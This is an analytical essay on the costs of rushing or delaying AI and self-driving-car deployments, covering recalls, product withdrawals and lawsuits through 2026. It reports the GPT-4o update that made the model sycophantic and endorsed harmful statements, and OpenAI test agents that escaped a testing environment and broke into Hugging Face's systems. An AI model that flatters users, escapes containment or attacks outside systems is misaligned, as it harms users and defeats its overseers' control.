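Waymo's safety figures are the best. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is a reduction of about 92%, the same as Waymo's researchers found in a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles. A car can be much safer than a human driver on an average mile and still be dangerous beside a school bus, because so few miles are driven near one.

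In April 2023, Cruise also reported that over its first million driverless miles it had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had in similar conditions. Six months later it lost its permits. Cruise seems to have had a rare but serious weakness that didn't show in the average, and to have lost its business partly for reasons that a crash rate doesn't measure.

Uber's test cars had driven too few miles for their death rate to show how safe they were. They had covered perhaps two or three million miles when one killed Herzberg. Human drivers in the US cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Uber's rate looks at least thirty times worse. But the 95% confidence interval for a rate based on a single death runs from roughly one to 200 deaths per 100 million miles, and its lower end is about the human average. The safety board's findings about Uber's management are much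 stronger evidence than the rate.

Tesla publishes the number of miles its customers drive between crashes and compares it with the US average. People use Autopilot mostly on main roads, which have fewer crashes per mile, and a human driver can intervene. Because the system is supervised, its crash rate doesn't measure how the software would perform alone and shouldn't be ranked with Waymo's.

### What four companies cannot prove

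Two of the four programmes closed, and Waymo, the slowest, survived. This is weak evidence that patience paid off, because Waymo would have had a 50% chance of surviving if the two closures had been chosen at random. Tesla's survival also counts against any simple rule that fast programmes fail.

The companies differ in many other ways. Alphabet could afford to fund Waymo for more than a decade without a profit, while Uber was losing money on its main business and GM had car factories to pay for. A rich owner allows a company both to wait and to survive an accident, which makes wealth a confounder. The four programmes also used different sensors, drove in different cities and dealt with different regulators. Four cases are too few for any statistical method to adjust for that many differences.

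We also know how fast the companies expanded mostly from news coverage, much of it published after the crashes. If Cruise had avoided its accident and grown to 4,000 cars, people might now call its 2023 expansion bold. To rank the companies fairly, we would need to know how many miles of testing each one required before it opened a new city or type of road, and whether it ever lowered that requirement. None of them has published a complete record.

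Waymo's own data could provide a better test than a comparison between companies. Waymo has opened in many cities, presumably after different amounts of local testing. Its data could show whether faults per mile were higher where it tested least, with the same owner, technology and safety culture in every city. Differences between the cities could still distort the results, since a company probably tests for longer where it expects the driving to be hard.

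## The costs of withdrawing AI products and the costs of delaying them

Chatbots and voice assistants have no equivalent of the recall systems for cars and medical devices. When a company withdraws one, it usually doesn't have to disclose the fault or how many people it affected, so the evidence comes from company statements, news reports and court papers. These sources are less complete than recall records, but some show why a company released a product when it did, or why it waited.

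In each of the seven cases below, a company either released an AI product or held it back, though it isn't always clear whether the company rushed. All seven cases are famous and involve rich or fast-growing companies, so they can't show how a small developer would have fared.

### ChatGPT and the chatbot Google kept to itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Staff reportedly had about two weeks' notice, and Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter. The launch was hasty compared with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, but OpenAI had been selling programmers access to similar models for months, so it already knew a good deal about how they behaved.

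ChatGPT made things up, as OpenAI had warned at launch that it would. In March 2023, OpenAI also took it offline for several hours because a serious privacy bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Neither problem did much to slow its growth. A year after launch, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and OpenAI led a market that had barely existed before.

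Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users showed that it wrote convincing nonsense. ChatGPT had the same weakness but stayed available. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientific writing, where invented facts are especially harmful, while OpenAI had promised very little. How much a fault harms a company seems to depend on what the company told people to expect, as well as on how long it tested the product.

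Google could have released a general chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. It had shown its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it in that form. Days after ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, the company was worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Entrepreneur quotes Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, as saying the "reputational risk" obliged Google to act "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo adds that Google's executives feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in its other products.

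A faulty chatbot could cost Google far more than OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $283 billion in 2022, so a scandal that drove away 1% of its business would have cost it about $2.8 billion a year. OpenAI had hardly any business to lose. The same chatbot could therefore be worth releasing for OpenAI but not for Google.

Google's delay in releasing a chatbot was also expensive. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after Google declined to release their chatbot, and founded a rival, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both of them back. That figure is about the best available estimate of what the delay cost, though it also paid for technology and staff. Google's caution had some basis, since families have sued Character.AI over harm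 to teenagers. Google lost the lead in the new market for chatbots, but its main business did not suffer in the way many people predicted, and Alphabet's revenue grew by about 9% in 2023.

### The Bard advertisement

Google's caution did not last long. On 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) describes a Twitter advertisement in which somebody asked Bard about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but The Conversation notes that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took them. On 8 February, when news of the error spread, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% and the company lost about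 $100 billion in market value.

People often cite that figure as the price of rushing an AI product. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) links the mistake to companies racing one another to market, and the timing does suggest a hurry. But the advertisement was not a deployment, because the public could not use Bard until 21 March. Someone could also have prevented the error by looking up one sentence about a telescope, without months of testing.

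The error also probably did not cause the whole fall. TechCentral (2023) attributes it partly to a company event that "failed to dazzle" and to fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, whose shares rose 3% on its own chatbot plans. Within a week, a researcher found that Microsoft's demonstration of Bing had also contained factual errors, including wrong figures from a company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall nearly as much. If investors had been punishing mistakes, we would expect them to punish both companies. They seem to have been more worried that Google was late.

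Alphabet's shares were back at their earlier level by April. A year after the advertisement they were roughly a third higher, but the Nasdaq index had risen by nearly as much, so most of that gain had little to do with Google. The episode did hurt morale. After the "demoralizing" demonstration, staff questioned the chief executive about the company's plans (Mollman, 2023). Google only had to correct an advertisement, which cost almost nothing.

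### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best account of a withdrawal, and it explains how the company came to release the update despite these problems.

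OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

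In OpenAI's usual checks before release, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions. Users also liked it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, though the company's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers went with the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

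More days of the same testing would probably not have helped, because the A/B test measured whether the model won users' approval, which is what its training had taught it to do. The validation looks thin, but whether it was also rushed is unclear, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how long the tests took or whether they were shorter than usual. Still, the experts' doubts gave the company a reason to stop and investigate, and a company in less of a hurry might have done so.

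OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It had finished the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has not published what any of this cost. It promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, and to add an optional testing phase with volunteers in some cases, so later updates may take longer.

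ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and more than 800 million six months later, so any customer backlash isn't visible in the totals. The effect on users is less clear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the faulty version endorsing harmful and delusional statements, and restoring the old model did not undo any harm to people who acted on such answers that weekend. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm that families attribute to GPT-4o, which could cost it far more than the rollback did.

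### Recall and Siri

Microsoft nearly released Recall without an important check. Recall regularly takes pictures of a computer's screen so that the owner can later search for what was on it. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship a preview on 18 June with the new Copilot+ PCs. Security researchers who obtained an early copy found that malicious software could easily read the stored text, which might include passwords and bank details.

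Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) records two changes of plan within a week. On 7 June the company announced that Recall would be off by default, that owners would have to prove they were present before searching, and that it would encrypt the search index. On 13 June it removed Recall from the launch and sent it first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished software. Microsoft added that it "typically" collects feedback from these testers before a wider release, so the original plan had skipped a step that the company itself regarded as normal. This makes Recall the clearest case of haste among the seven.

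It also did customers unusually little harm, because the faults came to light before anyone had bought a computer with Recall on it. Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash* reports that the new computers went on sale without their headline AI feature. Testers got it in November 2024, as an optional preview that they could remove completely, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*. The general release followed in April 2025, ten months late. Some of that time was needed anyway to build the encryption. Microsoft's total revenue grew by 15% in the year to June 2025, and any computer sales it lost are too small to see in that total.

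Apple had a similar problem with Siri, its voice assistant, except that it had already sold the phones. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) reports that Apple showed a more personal, AI-based Siri in June 2024, advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, then postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements in March 2025. Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that customers sued the same month.

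In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle legal claims over Siri. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to CTV News, but an American advertising watchdog had already concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". The Next Web reports that the payments will be $25 to $95 for each of about 36 million eligible devices, and that other legal claims over Siri are still open. Payments of that size are possible only if most eligible people don't claim, because even at $25 each and before lawyers' fees, $250 million covers only 10 million devices, or 28% of the total.

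Apple was cautious about deployment, since it held back a feature that wasn't ready, but hasty about advertising. The settlement can therefore be counted as a cost of delay or of haste, depending on which decision is considered. If Apple had said nothing about the feature in 2024, the same delay would have given buyers no false promise to sue over. But it might also have sold fewer phones, and it presumably advertised the feature to sell more. Apple's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $416 billion, so the settlement is roughly 0.06% of a year's sales. If the advertisements raised sales by even a small fraction of 1%, Apple may have come out ahead.

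### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to sell it to the public. The model's system card attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities, and the worry was mainly about hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security holes that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology firms and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the holes before attackers had a similar tool. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations.

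Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing the model for general use. In the meantime, Anthropic had built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

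Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year when it held the model back. If a general release would have added 10% to that, a figure invented for illustration, the nine-week delay cost about $520 million in sales. The true figure may be much lower because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. A company that already can't serve every customer loses less by delaying a release, which may make caution easier.

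The restricted release did not prevent a forced withdrawal. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for approved users. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that the government was concerned about a narrow technique for bypassing them, which had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the government's letter gave no details.

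The launch had signs of both care and hurry. Testing had taken thousands of hours, but Anthropic also said in the June announcement that it had wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if that meant blocking too many harmless requests. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general way around the safeguards in only "a brief initial testing window".

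The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes the company admitting that this change flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Customers therefore lost the model for 19 days, and the version that returned was slightly less convenient to use.

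Anthropic has not quantified the damage. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports only a warning in the company's prospectus that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm". Revenue kept rising, from $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to news reports collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). A full year has not yet passed, and nobody knows what third-quarter revenue would have been without the suspension.

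### When repair is cheap

These repairs differ enormously in price. Most of the difference comes from three things:

cost of a failure = cost of making the fix + (cost per copy × number of copies) + cost of harm before the fix takes effect

For a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, the middle term is close to zero. The developer keeps the old version and sends users' requests back to it, which is how OpenAI could replace a model for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Withdrawing a model without restoring an old one is even quicker. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute on the evening of the government's order. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order.

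Problems with AI hardware can be especially hard to correct after release. A company can easily update the software on a phone, but an update can't supply a feature that doesn't work yet, and buyers have already paid for the device. Physical faults are worse because software updates can't repair them. In 2024 Humane, a start-up that sold a wearable AI assistant for $699, told customers to stop using its charging case because the battery could catch fire. Humane shut the product down in February 2025 and sold much of what remained of the business to HP for $116 million.

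A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. When Meta took down the Galactica demonstration, people who had downloaded the model could go on using it. The direct cost to Meta was small because it had nobody to refund and no way to carry out a recall. Any harm from the remaining copies would fall mainly on other people, so most of it would not appear in Meta's accounts.

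The last term depends mostly on how long a fault goes unnoticed. After releasing the faulty version of GPT-4o, OpenAI took about two days to be sure it should roll it back, and then one day to do so. If one in every million of its 500 million weekly users had taken a seriously harmful step because of that version, an invented rate, that would be 500 people. A faster rollback would have helped only those who had not yet acted.

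Withdrawing a product also causes problems once people depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained about losing the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### Which cases support the claim

The table sorts the seven decisions by how they bear on the usual claim that haste costs a developer more than it gains.

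| Decision | Evidence of haste | Main known cost to the company | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, released | Some | Small next to its growth | Contradicts it |
| LaMDA, held back | None | Lead in a new market | Contradicts it |
| Bard, advertised | Some | $100 billion in share value, later regained | Ambiguous |
| GPT-4o update, released | Unclear | One rollback; lawsuits undecided | Ambiguous |
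| Recall, announced then held back | Strong | Ten months' delay | Supports it weakly |
| Siri, advertised then held back | Strong, in the advertising | $250 million | Supports it for advertising only |
| Mythos Preview, held back | None | Nine weeks of wider sales | Ambiguous |

ChatGPT and LaMDA count as one piece of evidence, since OpenAI's gain was largely Google's loss. It is strong evidence about being first in a new market, where an early product can win users before they get used to a competitor, but it doesn't apply well to a later update of a chatbot that people already use. Delaying the GPT-4o update for two more weeks would have done OpenAI very little harm, and by that measure the early release looks like a mistake, even though the company kept growing.

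The evidence from Mythos Preview is ambiguous for a different reason. Anthropic could afford to wait, but its growth in 2026 may have come more from the strength of its models than from its restraint, and the costly suspension came after the wait was over. If the government had instead objected to the April model, when no new safeguards were in place, the suspension might have lasted much longer than 19 days.

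Google, Microsoft and Apple announced Bard, Recall and a new Siri feature before the public could use them, and the costs that followed came from the difference between what each company promised and what its product could do. Apple needed to test its feature before advertising it, because more testing before deployment would not have prevented the problem when the feature was never deployed during the period covered by the settlement.

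## Fines, lawsuits and regulators' orders

Apple's settlement over Siri was about what the company had advertised, not how long it had tested the product. Most legal cases over AI are similar, because few laws forbid releasing a product quickly. Regulators and private plaintiffs may cite haste as evidence, but they usually have to prove something else, such as deception, an unfair business practice, a breach of privacy, a defective product or a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's rights).

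Evidence that a company rushed matters more for some legal claims than for others. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a memo cancelling a planned safety test could be decisive. In a deception case, short testing matters mainly if the company had told people that it tested thoroughly. Haste hardly matters under strict liability, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence, though a court deciding on punitive damages may still consider why the company rushed.

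Two laws come closer to prohibiting rushed deployment, though neither sets a minimum time for testing or risk assessment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised a test in its framework and then skipped it to meet a launch date could break this law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before deploying it, if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

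News reports often blur allegations and findings. A plaintiff who wants to win has an incentive to describe a harmful launch as reckless in the complaint. A settlement ends the dispute, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Only a court, a jury or a regulator with the power to decide can make a finding, and a higher court may overturn it.

### California and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

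California began a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced a demand for documents (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees.

One of the suit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name is largely a consumer-protection law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI in fact left out or removed safeguards during experiments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that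 agents had escaped.

The other claim is public nuisance. California argues that unsafe experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and private citizens should not have to pay to protect themselves. The state wants the court to make those who run the experiments bear these costs.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, adds that by the state's count the company had publicly reported only 27 of these events. If both figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. Researchers who use incident databases seldom get such a direct estimate of how much a company leaves out. The events were not all alike, however. Rijo notes that Bonta's press release calls them "cyber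 incidents", while the complaint describes only some of them as attacks on outside parties.

California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court agrees, OpenAI could end up like Cruise, which was damaged more by its treatment of regulators than by the original accident.

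In its complaint, the state presents speed as a motive, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The alleged breach of internal policies comes fairly close to haste, since the company's own policies were a standard set before the failure. But OpenAI was testing these models and had not deployed them, so the intrusion, like the death caused by Uber's test car, is not an example of rushed deployment. Longer testing would not have helped either, because the environment could not contain the agents and they would have had more time to escape.

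California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models, to make it give up any profits from the alleged practices, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

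OpenAI announced the intrusion itself, so the dispute is mainly about whether the company should have foreseen it and whether it misled people about its precautions. The reply that every lab has this problem may make OpenAI look less unusually careless, but it may also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. The court has not yet ruled on these questions.

### Florida and eight other states

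Florida's case is more directly about deployment. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that both "prioritized speed to market and commercial gain over user safety" and disregarded warnings from inside and outside the company. The complaint refers to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

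Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. None of the counts is for haste itself. The alleged rush matters most to the two negligence counts. Florida could fail to prove it and still win on the others, for example by showing that OpenAI knew of dangers to children and called the product safe anyway.

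According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry a chief executive more than a fine that shareholders would pay.

The arguments in the case have so far been about procedure. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September. Later that month, Florida asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Florida prosecutors are also conducting a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a mass shooting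 at Florida State University in April 2025.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This allegation is the most likely way that short testing could become part of a deception case. The states would have to show what OpenAI told the public about its tests and what testing it did.

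Most of the states' language is about profit, but Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, mentioned speed. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes her on companies that treat children as "lab rats" in "a race to be the first or the biggest". She was speaking to the press, though, and a court would need evidence of particular decisions.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the states' strategy to New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in further relief. New Mexico did not need to show that Meta had launched anything too soon, and other states have little need to argue about testing schedules if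 they can prove that a company hid a danger it knew about.

OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections that many rival products lack, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states reply that the new version may be no safer. British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting, and 42 states are jointly investigating the company, so more cases could follow.

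### Suits by families

The most specific allegation of haste comes from a private lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and cut planned safety evaluation from months to a week. Other families who sued in November 2025 made much the same allegation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

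The alleged week of testing is consistent with the two and a half months that outside experts spent on GPT-4o, because the week refers to OpenAI's internal tests for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that those tests were shortened. If OpenAI had planned to spend much longer on them, it was hasty by its own standard.

Proving that the haste caused the harm would be harder, and a company that rushed is not necessarily liable for a particular death. Tests for catastrophic risks cover things like help with building weapons, so another month of them would probably not have revealed how the model responds to a distressed teenager who talks to it for months. The families therefore need to show that OpenAI would have run a more relevant test if it had waited, or that it knew of the danger without any test.

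By October 2026, dozens of private suits against OpenAI were under way, some of them over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts accept the second argument, product liability claims will fail regardless of how well the company tested. OpenAI has also invoked free speech, but a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

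Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

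Character.AI's founders left Google after it declined to release their chatbot. One of them, Noam Shazeer, said in an interview that he wanted to advance the technology quickly, without waiting five years to solve all the problems. The lawsuits against Character.AI could therefore have tested the claim that haste leads to costly failures, but in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury will now decide in those cases whether Character.AI launched too early, and outsiders can't tell what the launch cost it. The company had also given up some business by then, because it had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

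A trial in one of the remaining cases could be useful whatever the verdict, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test schedules, which public lists of testing times don't include. Families who settle may get their money sooner, but the documents often stay secret.

### Sexualised images from Grok

At the end of 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok began turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. California opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and demanded on 16 January that xAI stop. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. The state gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

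California alleged that xAI had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it as a selling point, not that the company had rushed. If that is right, xAI made a deliberate design choice, and longer testing might only have confirmed that the feature worked. Testing how people could misuse it would have been more relevant, but the company would also have had to act on the results.

On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X, the social network that carries Grok, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them in the EU. If the Commission finds that it had not, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Such a finding would officially confirm that checks were missing, but it would not show whether X skipped the assessment to save time or because it didn't think one was necessary.

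A Dutch court acted faster. In March 2026 it ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. xAI would owe nothing if it obeyed the order. The timing of the launch played no part in the case.

### The FTC and Italy's privacy authority

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has dealt with untested AI more often than with rushed AI. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The alleged conduct ran from 2012 to 2020, which left plenty of time for testing, so the lack of testing was not obviously due to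 haste.

DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC's order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, is now weak evidence. The commission, under new leadership, set the order aside in December 2025, partly because it thought the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In September 2025, the commission also began a study of companion chatbots and demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

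Sums in FTC cases are small partly because the commission cannot impose a civil penalty in most first-time deception cases, though it can if a company later violates an order. The order is therefore often the main sanction.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about this, and had failed to report a March 2023 bug that exposed users' conversation titles.

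A slower launch would have given OpenAI time to fix some of these problems, but the Garante punished breaches of privacy law that no amount of testing would have made lawful. The €15 million fine is the best-known European penalty against a chatbot developer. OpenAI called it disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI still had to pay legal fees and went a month without Italian users.

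### How often the cases are about haste

| Authority or plaintiff | Conduct | Haste alleged or found? | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Unsafe testing, misleading assurances | Alleged, as a motive | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus profits | Allegations, November 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Harm to users, deception | Alleged | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages | Allegations, June 2026 |
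| Eight states v. OpenAI | Harm to users, deception | Alleged by one attorney general, to the press | Civil penalties | Allegations, October 2026 |
| Families v. OpenAI | Deaths after use of ChatGPT | Alleged in detail | Damages | Allegations |
| Families v. Character.AI and Google | Deaths and other harm to minors | Alleged | Undisclosed | Settlement, January 2026 |
| California and xAI | Sexualised images | No | None in the letter | Demand to stop, January 2026 |
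| European Commission and X | Grok's risks | No, but asks about checks before release | Up to 6% of revenue | Investigation opened January 2026 |
| Dutch court and xAI | Sexualised images | No | €100,000 per day if xAI disobeys | Court order, March 2026 |
| FTC and Rite Aid | Inaccurate facial recognition | No; missing tests alleged | None | Settlement, December 2023 |
| FTC and DoNotPay | Unproven claims | No; missing tests alleged | $193,000 | Settlement, final in 2025 |
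| FTC and Rytr | Fake reviews | No | None | Settlement, set aside December 2025 |
| Italy's Garante and OpenAI | Breaches of privacy law | No | €15 million | Finding, annulled March 2026 |

Someone alleged haste in five of these twelve matters, but no court or regulator has found it in any. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportion doesn't show how common such allegations are. It does suggest that enforcement depends much more on harm, broken promises and missing safeguards than on how quickly a system was deployed. Car and medical device regulators also act on defects, regardless of how long the maker spent on testing.

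The five cases are also weaker evidence because, in each, the plaintiff called the company hasty only after people had been harmed or an intrusion had occurred. A developer that cuts testing short and is lucky can therefore expect no penalty, while one that tests carefully may still be accused of recklessness in a lawsuit if it is unlucky.

### Penalties set against revenue

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. At $2,500 each, about 54,800 violations would add up to one day's revenue. Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so $50 billion is a reasonable figure for a leading developer.

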